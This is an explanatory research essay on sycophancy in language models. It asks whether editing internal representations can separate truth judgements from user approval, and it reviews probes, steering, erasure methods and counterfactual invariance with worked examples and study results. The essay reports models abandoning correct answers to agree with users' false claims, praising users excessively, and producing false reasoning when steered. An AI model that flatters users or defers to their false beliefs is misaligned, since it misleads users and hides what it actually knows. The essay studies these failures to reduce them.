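# Can truthfulness be made invariant to approval by editing a language model's representations?

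## Truth, approval and the editing of activations

Sycophantic agreement is a failure in which a language model agrees with a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when the user expresses no view. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave a four-choice science question to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With no hint, the model correctly picked D, helium. When the user added "I believe the answer is (B)", it picked B, hydrogen. The question, the options and the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) were the same both times. One proposed remedy is to find the part of the model's internal state that represents approval of a claim and remove it, so that the model's judgement of whether the claim is true no longer depends on who approves of it.

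Current commercial models still follow users in this way, but at very different rates. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so these rates include cases where the user corrected the model as well as cases where the user misled it.

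### Activations, directions and edits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). The vector at a given layer is the token's activation. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

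h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Here h enters the layer and h″ leaves it, and LN rescales the vector to a standard size. Attn is attention, the only step that moves information from one token to another. It consists of many attention heads, each of which selects information from earlier tokens and brings it to the current one. MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both steps add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the activation is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. In the helium example, the user's "(B)" can affect the answer only because attention heads carry information about it toward the end of the prompt.

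A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Its weights form a vector too, and therefore a direction in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction of this kind for truth in LLaMA-2, an older family of open models. They recorded activations for simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and subtracted the average over the false statements from the average over the true ones:

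θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference-in-means direction, θ. The probe built from it computes σ(θ·x) for an activation x, where the logistic function σ maps the score θ·x to a value between 0 and 1.

The more common method, logistic regression, searches for the weights that best separate the two classes. Marks and Tegmark point out that if a second property varies in the data, and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression adjusts its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that property. The resulting weights classify well but are a poor estimate of the direction along which truth itself varies. In their experiments, difference-in-means probes classified about as accurately as the alternatives, and intervening along the directions these probes found had more effect on the models' outputs. The second result matters more for editing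 a model, because a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Testing whether the output relies on that information requires changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

There are two basic ways to change it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction w to the activation while the model runs:

h ← h + αw

Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

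h ← h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, where ŵ is w divided by its length

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how steering and projection differ. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) for claims that the user favours and (1, −1) for claims that the user does not. The difference-in-means direction for approval is then (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering with α = 0.5 moves a claim's activation from (2, 1) to (3.5, 3), close to the favoured average. Projection first measures how far the original activation extends along the direction, (3×2 + 4×1)/5 = 2, and subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). Projection moves both averages to (1.12, −0.84), whereas steering shifts them by the same amount and preserves the gap between them. Steering can therefore make the later layers process every claim as more or less favoured, while projection aims to prevent them from distinguishing favoured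 claims from unfavoured ones.

### Truth, assent and knowledge

Truth is a property of a claim and does not depend on any model. Marks and Tegmark restrict it to plain factual matters, such as the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Assent is the model's endorsement of a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Knowledge cannot be observed directly, so researchers count a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer to a neutral prompt. Vennemeyer and colleagues analyse only questions that pass this test, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. Chen and colleagues also swapped the letters and the texts of the answer options, and kept a question only if the model's choice followed the correct text each time, which rules out a memorised letter.

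Vennemeyer and colleagues use an arithmetic example to distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies 5 despite knowing the answer is 6, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model replies 6, the model is again repeating the user's answer, but the agreement is genuine. Simply making the model more contrary would reduce sycophantic agreement, but it would also lead the model to answer 5 to a user who had correctly said 6. A low rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness. The better measure is whether the model agrees with users when they are right and disagrees when they are wrong.

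### Three senses of approval

The word "approval" covers several things in this literature, and an edit that removes one of them need not touch the others.

One sense of "approval" is the user's approval. The user may state a belief that shows which answer they would approve of ("I believe the answer is (B)"), or the model may have grounds to expect approval or disapproval, for instance because the user will read the reply and respond. Shapira and colleagues separated the two by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader of facts would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. A stated opinion can evidently sway an answer even when the user won't see it, so "approval" in this sense need not mean that the model is trying to please the user.

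Agreeing with users is also different from complimenting them. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) note that a model may disagree with someone while praising them lavishly, or agree without any praise. They found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning and in 0.3% of its replies on chemistry questions. Going by these figures, flattery is rare where answers are easiest to check, so suppressing it would do little for factual accuracy.

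A model can also evaluate a claim favourably when the prompt contains no user opinion. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked models to support or oppose 175 value statements, including "Abortion should be a legal option." They call this kind of evaluation valence, or "what is good", and compare it with assent, or "what is true". Through valence, a model could come to assent to a claim because it sounds kind or respectable.

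The remaining sense of approval is human ratings, the preferences between answers that developers collect from people and use as a reward during training. The activations don't contain these ratings when the model runs, so an edit can change only the traces the ratings left. "Approval signal" therefore means here the user's approval and the model's own evaluation, both of which the activations can represent.

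### How ratings can favour agreement

The usual method for learning from ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to a prompt and choose one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Further training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers.

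Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how RLHF affects agreement. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of agreement, initially 1 to 4, grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the rate of agreement rises to about 40%. If the model had almost never agreed before training, the same difference in score would have changed the rate very little.

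Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with a user's false belief over correcting it. They inserted false beliefs into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. For those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew, while for the other prompts it made agreement rarer.

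*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of one assistant, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their standing instructions. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. All four scored between 53% and 55% on ordinary knowledge questions. A simulated user then argued repeatedly for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Final accuracy was 81.9% for the accuracy-first version, 59.6% for the plain one, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. The instructions changed what the model would agree to under pressure but left its knowledge about the same.

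Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant. They rated the accuracy-first assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower on satisfaction than all the others, and lower on trust than the plain assistant (3.73 against 4.26). The sycophantic versions did no better than the plain one, so adding flattery to the model's normal behaviour had no measurable benefit. Naveed and Fain caution that the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. They add that the accuracy-first assistant may have lost points for how it disagreed rather than for disagreeing.

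*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) provides some evidence that people prefer agreement itself, not just a warm tone. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, people rated replies that took their side in a personal conflict about 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that did not. They also trusted the sycophantic source more and were more inclined to return to it. One experiment varied warmth of tone separately from agreement, and tone alone had no significant effect on quality ratings. However, the experiments concerned social advice, where no fact was at stake.

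Ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families after each stage of training. Most of it was already present after pre-training on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations, before the models had learned from any preference data. The preference stage raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the benchmark closest to the helium example, in which a user pushes back against a correct answer, the raw pre-trained models gave in more often than the finished ones (78% against 68% for OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters). These models are small, and how much each stage contributes may differ in larger ones. The results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that ratings amplify a tendency the model already has, and they suggest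 that better ratings alone would leave much of the problem in place.

### The decoupling proposal

Lu and colleagues suggest acting on the model's internal state instead. In their experiments, they identified a single direction, the valence-assent axis (VAA), that represents both how favourably a model evaluates a claim and whether it assents to it. They recommend that future work "use representational editing to decouple the VAA from the model's knowledge base". They hope this will lead to models that reason coherently and keep their independence of judgement.

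Lu and colleagues did not carry out the edit, and their one sentence about it leaves much unspecified. Taken literally, separating assent from knowledge would leave a model with no basis for agreeing with a true claim. A more useful edit would keep assent dependent on what the model knows but remove its dependence on whether anyone, including the model, likes the claim. Even a perfect edit of that kind would not guarantee truth, because the model would still assent to false claims where its knowledge is wrong. In a smaller model, Lu and colleagues found that the axis aligned well with the model's own answers and less well with the correct ones, and they interpret it as reflecting confidence more than correctness. They also warn that the axis may be only the strongest linear trace of a more complex structure, in which case an edit along one direction would miss part of the signal.

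The angle between the truth direction and the approval direction also limits the edit. If the cosine of that angle is c, projecting out approval shrinks the truth direction to √(1 − c²) of its original length, which is about 87% when c = 0.5 and about 31% when c = 0.95. If the two directions coincide, projecting out approval removes the truth direction entirely.

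## What invariance to approval requires

An edit meant to make a model's judgements invariant to approval could aim at any of four conditions:

- Absence: the activations carry no information about which claims the user or the model favours.
- Absence within truth values: the activations do not distinguish favoured true claims from unfavoured true claims, or favoured false claims from unfavoured false claims.
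- Non-reliance: the answer does not depend on the approval signal, although the activations may still contain it.
- Counterfactual invariance: the answer stays the same when approval changes and nothing else does.

Counterfactual invariance comes closest to what a user needs. In the helium example, it means the model picks D whether or not the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". Most erasure methods are designed for absence instead, which researchers can check with a probe. An edit can satisfy one of these conditions while moving the model further from meeting another.

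### Absence overall and absence within truth values

If users are right more often than they are wrong, the claims they favour are mostly true, so any information about truth in the activations also helps to predict approval. Removing all information about approval would therefore remove some information about truth.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) studies this problem for hospitals that want to share the vectors a model computes from medical images without revealing sensitive facts about patients. It distinguishes two ways a recipient could learn such a fact. Imputation is guessing the fact from a diagnosis the recipient is allowed to know. Conditional leakage is whatever the vectors reveal about the fact among patients with the same diagnosis. If we replace the diagnosis with truth W and the sensitive fact with approval Z, imputation is harmless, because it reflects only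 users' tendency to favour true claims. Conditional leakage, however, could lead a model to treat two equally true claims differently.

Their Proposition 1 concerns linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe predicts approval better than a constant guess. This holds exactly when favoured and unfavoured claims have the same average activation. The average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average activation, so if both groups have the same average activation, every linear score has the same average in both.

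The proposition is that if truth and approval are associated and the activations keep a linear truth signal, linear guardedness cannot hold both overall and within each truth value. To prove it, let s be any linear score. Let π₁ be the share of true claims among favoured claims and π₀ the share among unfavoured claims. Association means π₁ and π₀ differ.

1. Suppose that linear guardedness holds within each truth value. Then s has the same average g₁ over favoured and unfavoured true claims, and the same average g₀ over favoured and unfavoured false claims.
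2. The average of s over all favoured claims is π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀. Over all unfavoured claims it is π₀g₁ + (1 − π₀)g₀.
3. The difference between these two averages is (π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀).
4. Overall linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since π₁ − π₀ is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀.

Every linear score then has the same average for true and false claims, so no linear truth signal remains.

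The proof uses only averages, so it holds for a language model's activations as well as for image vectors, and for any method of erasure. The conflict also remains under stronger erasure. He and colleagues prove that if the activations contain no information about approval, linear or nonlinear, but still contain some about truth, they must reveal approval among claims of the same truth value.

When truth and approval are not associated, both conditions can hold, but the absence of information about approval overall does not guarantee its absence among true claims or among false claims. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that users approve of claims at random, and that the activations record only whether the user is mistaken. Users are mistaken equally often about claims they approve of and claims they don't, so this record alone gives no information about approval. But anyone who also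 knows whether the claim is true can work out exactly whether the user approves of it.

### A worked example

Suppose each claim has a truth value t and an approval value a, both either +1 or −1, and the two agree for 80% of claims. Half of the claims are true. The activation has two coordinates, t plus noise and a plus noise, where the noise is independent and has standard deviation 0.5. The sign of the truth coordinate matches t about 98% of the time, and approval has no effect on this reading.

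Approved claims have an average activation of (0.6, 1), because 80% of them are true and 20% false. Disapproved claims average (−0.6, −1). A linear score ut + va has the same average for both groups only if 0.6u + v = 0. Apart from its scale, one score meets this condition, t − 0.6a, and it is all that overall linear erasure leaves behind. The noise in this score has a standard deviation of about 0.58, which gives the following results when a positive score counts as "true":

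| Claims | Share of all claims | Average score | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved truths | 40% | 0.4 | 75% |
| Disapproved truths | 10% | 1.6 | 99.7% |
| Approved falsehoods | 10% | −1.6 | 99.7% |
| Disapproved falsehoods | 40% | −0.4 | 75% |

Overall accuracy falls from about 98% to about 80%. The score also now depends on approval, which it did not before. Approval lowers a true claim's score from 1.6 to 0.4. Linear guardedness still holds because approved claims average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 and disapproved claims also average 0, so a linear probe for approval would not detect the dependence.

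Erasing approval within each truth value avoids the damage. t is constant among true claims and among false claims, so within each group, approved and disapproved claims differ on average only in the approval coordinate. The eraser removes that coordinate and leaves t intact, which preserves the 98% accuracy. A probe can still guess approval correctly about 79% of the time, but only because approved claims are mostly true.

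A researcher could get the same result here by fitting an ordinary eraser to balanced data, in which users approve of half the true claims and half the false ones. However, the example is favourable in that it gives truth and approval separate coordinates, which a real model might not do.

### The conflict in image models

He and colleagues ran their experiments on images, not text. They compared LEACE, a standard method of overall linear erasure, with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which erases within each value of the permitted label. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

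Their main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which treats the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE reduced it only to 0.865. The probe originally detected collapsed lungs more easily when a tube was present, but after LEACE it detected them less easily, the same reversal as in the worked example.

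Classifiers could still detect the tube after either method when the diagnosis was known. The researchers' strongest classifiers had a conditional AUROC of 0.870 before erasure, 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after TC-LEACE. Much of the remaining information was nonlinear, which neither method targets. On new images, a linear classifier did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 against 0.606), which He and colleagues link to having only about 100 images that show a tube but no collapsed lung for fitting that part of the eraser. The eraser's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it.

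They then tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. For a linear probe, overall erasure reduced AUROC mainly in the most strongly associated third of pairs. In that third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss they attribute to the conflict. It did not help with weakly associated pairs, and its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

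For language models, the size of the problem therefore depends on how closely approval follows truth in the data used to fit the eraser, and on what processes the edited activations. In the radiograph experiment, LEACE reduced AUROC for collapsed lungs by only 0.021 for a small neural network, compared with 0.176 for the linear probe, because the network could recover truth-related information that the probe could not. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may lose less than the worked example suggests, but they may also recover more of the approval signal.

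### Encoding and reliance

Both forms of absence concern what the activations encode. A model can encode approval without using it to judge a claim. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on gender. Similarly, a reward model may detect that an answer agrees with the user but should not prefer the answer for that reason.

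Some encoding of approval is useful. A model that tells a user "it isn't hydrogen, because hydrogen has only one proton" has to represent the user's belief that the answer is hydrogen. If an edit removed all trace of the user's opinion, the model could still give the right answer but could no longer address the mistake. Under non-reliance, the model can use that information to compose its reply but not to judge what is true.

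*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues of whether a model relies on a property. They used a linear probe to find the property's direction, removed that direction and measured how much the model's performance changed. A large change suggests that the model was using the property, but the removal itself can also do damage. In the worked example, overall erasure of approval cut accuracy from 98% to 80% even though the original reading ignored approval. The drop in accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the reading had relied on approval.

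Fel and colleagues instead measured reliance by how much an output changes when the activation moves along the unwanted direction, and penalised that quantity during training. This reduced sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while newly fitted linear probes could still detect the concept, so reducing reliance on a concept doesn't require erasing it.

The user's opinion can still affect the answer despite non-reliance at one layer, because an edit can block only the influence that passes through the place where it acts. Suppose the user's "(B)" has already changed what earlier layers computed about the facts, moving the truth coordinate for helium from 1 to −0.2. A later layer that ignores the approval coordinate will still treat the true claim as false.

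### Changing approval and nothing else

The definition of counterfactual invariance comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some property Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Their opening example is a program that rates the sentiment of reviews, which should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same rating. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, applies the same idea to sycophancy by requiring the same answer to two prompts that have the same meaning and differ only in the preference the user reveals.

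Veitch and colleagues assumed that only one version of each text exists, so they looked for statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must show. They found that the pattern depends on what caused the data. If the true label affects the text, as a viewer's rating of a film affects the review, predictions must be independent of Z within each label. If the text affects the label, and the label and Z are associated only through a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of Z overall. These two requirements are generally incompatible, for the reason given in He and colleagues' proof. Choosing between them requires a view about why truth and approval are associated.

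If users favour true claims because they know something about the subject, it is more natural to require that the model's assent be independent of users' approval among true claims and among false claims separately. A model can fail this requirement even if approval did not influence its answers. Many people believe popular misconceptions, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the same ones. Among false claims, it would then assent most often to those that users favour, even if it never saw a user's opinion.

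A lack of correlation with approval also doesn't show that the answers are invariant to it. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example that can be adapted to approval. Suppose a model calls half of all claims true whether the user approves or disapproves of them, but each answer flips when the user's approval does. The answers are then uncorrelated with approval, even though none of them is invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of statistical independences limits how often answers change.

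They also show that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant to Z only if it uses nothing that Z influences. The exceptions require separate influences to cancel exactly. An edit that tries to subtract approval's influence from activations needs such a cancellation, so in practice the aim is to make the remaining influence small.

Language models make the direct test much easier, because an experimenter can ask the same question twice and change only the user's stated opinion. How favourably the model itself evaluates a claim is harder to vary. Rewording the claim to sound kinder may also change what it asserts, so researchers have to change the evaluation inside the model, for instance by steering.

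Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far 18 models are from invariance. They took 349 claims and generated 32 prompts about each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Other language models then estimated the probability v that each prompt implied for the claim and the probability c that the tested model's reply implied. For each claim, they fitted the line

log-odds(c) = α + b · log-odds(v)

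and averaged the slopes b, multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, if a user goes from undecided to 90% sure, a reply that would have implied 50% implies about 61% instead.

In conversation, scores for current flagship models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 reached 19. Near-invariance in conversation evidently does not carry over to other kinds of request. Scores also depend on how the prompts are written. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. An average near zero can also result from positive and negative shifts that cancel out.

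### When a user's opinion is evidence

Botas and colleagues excluded prompts that contained new evidence, because a model should respond to evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a bare opinion can be evidence too. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and users are right about such questions 80% of the time. If a model considers the answers equally likely, hearing the user choose B should raise its probability for B to 80%. If it was already 95% sure of A, the user's choice should lower that to about 83%, and its answer should still be A. Complete invariance would discard useful information in the uncertain case. On this view, sycophancy is giving the user's opinion more weight than it deserves.

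To separate the two, Atwell and colleagues asked models for probabilities under three conditions: with no opinion stated, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. They counted the extra shift in the user condition as sycophancy. This assumes that the user and the third party are equally likely to be right, which a real conversation may give reason to doubt. They also compared each model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from its own earlier estimates. Sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already reacted too strongly to evidence, but sometimes reduced it in models that reacted too weakly.

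In their study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues tested how much of the user's influence on a model's answers is specific to the user. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, then added a sentence attributing a plausible wrong answer to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

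Credible sources swayed the models far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. When a source and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched more often to the source's. The user still had more influence than a friend or stranger. That difference may reflect deference to the user, but a user who only reports a friend's opinion may also seem less convinced of it.

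The user's influence was about the same when only a private grader would see the answer. To check that the models had understood this instruction, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and added a separate task in which the best choice depended on the recipient. However, both versions of the prompt stated that the model's score depended only on factual accuracy, so the experiment shows only that an audience makes little difference when approval brings no reward. It does not test what happens when approval is rewarded.

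These results suggest that much of what looks like a wish to please is a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. If so, weakening it could also make a model less willing to accept corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it also adopted suggestions from credible sources much less often, even when they were correct (27% against 98%). Within a single model, instructions and steering meant to reduce sycophancy made the model less likely to adopt suggestions from either the user or credible sources.

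Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 of its billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers and mattered little for ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and general abilities remained largely intact. But the models also became less likely to correct their own mistakes when a reliable source pointed to the right answer. When the researchers repeated the selection using examples of reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviours therefore share part of their mechanism, but far from all of it.

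In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how often models give up a correct answer under pressure alone with how often they correct a wrong one after reading relevant evidence. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" It corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when given a reference note, but only 53.9% when the user presented the same note as their own view. The other three models they tested also made fewer corrections when the note was presented as the user's view. Models can therefore give too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion and too little to a user's evidence. An edit that only reduced the user's influence would make the second error worse.

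On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave up its correct answers less often after training to resist pressure, by 33 percentage points, but it also corrected its wrong answers less often, by 54 points with a reference note and 49 points with a note from the user. In the four models, the average shift in activations caused by pressure and the average shift caused by evidence had a cosine of 0.40 to 0.84, typically around 0.6. At 0.6, projecting out the pressure direction would shorten the evidence direction to 80% of its length. Some of this overlap may arise only because Ma and colleagues measured both shifts against a conversation with no follow-up message, so both include the effect of receiving any message. When they made the two directions perpendicular before steering, the number of settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing submission to pressure rose from 5 to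 10 out of 36.

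## Whether truth and approval share a direction

An edit can remove a model's representation of approval and leave its representation of truth intact only if the two are separable. Lu and colleagues found a valence-assent axis, which suggests that they are hard to separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues found different directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, which suggests the opposite. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things.

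### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. They selected 134 of their value statements so that the model supported about half and opposed the rest, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these activations varied most, called the first principal component. The method needs no labels, so the researchers did not specify in advance what the direction should represent.

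At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and an activation's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice to support or oppose the statement. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. The researchers chose layer 28 because the component there depended least on whether the model answered with a letter or a rating from 0 to 9.

They compared this axis with two others, each the first component from a different task. For the valence axis, the model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For the truth axis, it judged whether 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", were right or wrong. In each comparison, they scored the same activations on both axes. The scores correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth. A second truth axis, from a task using correct and incorrect simple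 sums, gave a correlation of 0.988.

Steering along the axis from the value statements affected all of these domains. It made the model rate news headlines as more positive and prefer the favourable word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

For factual claims, the researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning and then answer. Steering it toward the wrong answer lowered its accuracy and changed the reasoning to match. In one case, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. On a question about frogs and toads, it cited their differences when steered toward "no" and their biological classification when steered toward "yes". Lu and colleagues call false reasoning that supports its conclusion a coherent hallucination.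 Steering toward wrong answers on factual questions made such hallucinations more common in all eight models they tested, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. On the alphabetical task, only four of the eight were accurate enough without steering to be worth testing.

The axis also controlled open-ended arguments. When the model had to critically evaluate debatable statements such as "Aliens have visited Earth," its arguments shifted from opposition to support as steering moved from one extreme to the other. About 67% of the arguments were still sound under the strongest steering toward opposition, compared with 37% under the strongest steering toward support. Several of the statements were conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, which may be why sound arguments against them were easier to produce.

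### Correlated scores and parallel axes

Scores on two axes can correlate at 0.995 even when the axes point in different directions. In their supplement, Lu and colleagues also correlated the axis vectors entry by entry, which gives roughly the cosine of the angle between them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the result was only 0.556 for the judgement and valence axes and 0.640 for the judgement and truth axes.

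The two measures differ because the correlation of scores also depends on the activations. For directions a and b, it is

corr(a·x, b·x) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations x vary along each direction. If they vary mostly along one direction, any two axes with a substantial component along it will give similar scores.

Suppose the truth axis is (1, 0) and the judgement axis is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. Over a set of true and false claims, the first coordinate x has a standard deviation of 10, mostly due to truth, and the second coordinate y varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The scores on the two axes, x and 0.6x + 0.8y, correlate at 0.99. Projecting out the judgement axis leaves only 0.8x − 0.6y. Here x contributes a standard deviation of 8 and y only 0.6, so true and false claims remain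 easy to tell apart.

In Qwen2.5-14B, where the cosine between the two axes is 0.64, projecting out the judgement axis would leave about 77% of the length of the truth axis, compared with 10% at a cosine of 0.995. Later layers might not be able to use what remained, though, and Lu and colleagues did not try the projection.

Their steering results also do not show whether truth and approval share a direction, because steering along one axis can change factual answers whenever the two axes overlap, even if they are far from identical. In the example, adding 10 units along the judgement axis moves the truth coordinate by 6.

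### The truth or the model's own answer

Lu and colleagues also tested whether scores on the axis predicted the model's own answers to the alphabetical questions better than they predicted the correct answers. The table gives these results as AUROC, along with the two measures of similarity between the judgement and truth axes.

| Model | Correlation of scores | Similarity of vectors | AUROC, model's answers | AUROC, correct answers | Model's accuracy |
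|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.999 | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.947 | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.660 | 0.986 | 0.916 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.741 | 0.382 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.950 | 0.511 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.995 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.526 | 0.978 | 0.961 | 90% |
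| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.988 | 0.606 | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

Given these figures, "assent axis" is a better name than "truth axis" for the smaller models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the study's main model, assent and truth are hard to tell apart because the model answered 92% of the questions correctly. In the largest model, the scores tracked truth more closely than assent. They separated true from false statements almost perfectly, although 22% of the model's answers were wrong. Mistral-7B's answers were no better than guessing, yet its scores ranked a true statement above a false one 89% of the time. An assent axis can evidently contain more information about truth than the model's answers do, so removing it calls for caution.

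The axis might also represent a general readiness to affirm, which is simpler than assent to a claim. In all the judgement tasks, the favourable answer was also the affirmative one ("support", "positive", "right" or "yes"). Lu and colleagues varied the answer format, so the axis is unlikely to represent a particular word or letter, but this does not distinguish assent from readiness to affirm. Asking whether a claim is wrong would help distinguish them, because answering "yes" would mean rejecting the claim. Their prompts did not include such questions.

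Their alphabetical statements also included no negated ones, such as "'a' does not come before 'b'". This matters because an axis that works on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) derived an axis from affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked the false negated statement above the true one. Vicidomini then computed the leading component from pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated. This component had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction, along which the representation of truth differs between affirmative and negated statements. It had a cosine of only 0.157 with a general truth direction, which classified negated statements well (AUROC 0.954). The strongest component in a set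 of true and false statements may therefore not represent truth, at least in a model this small.

### Approval, confidence and valence

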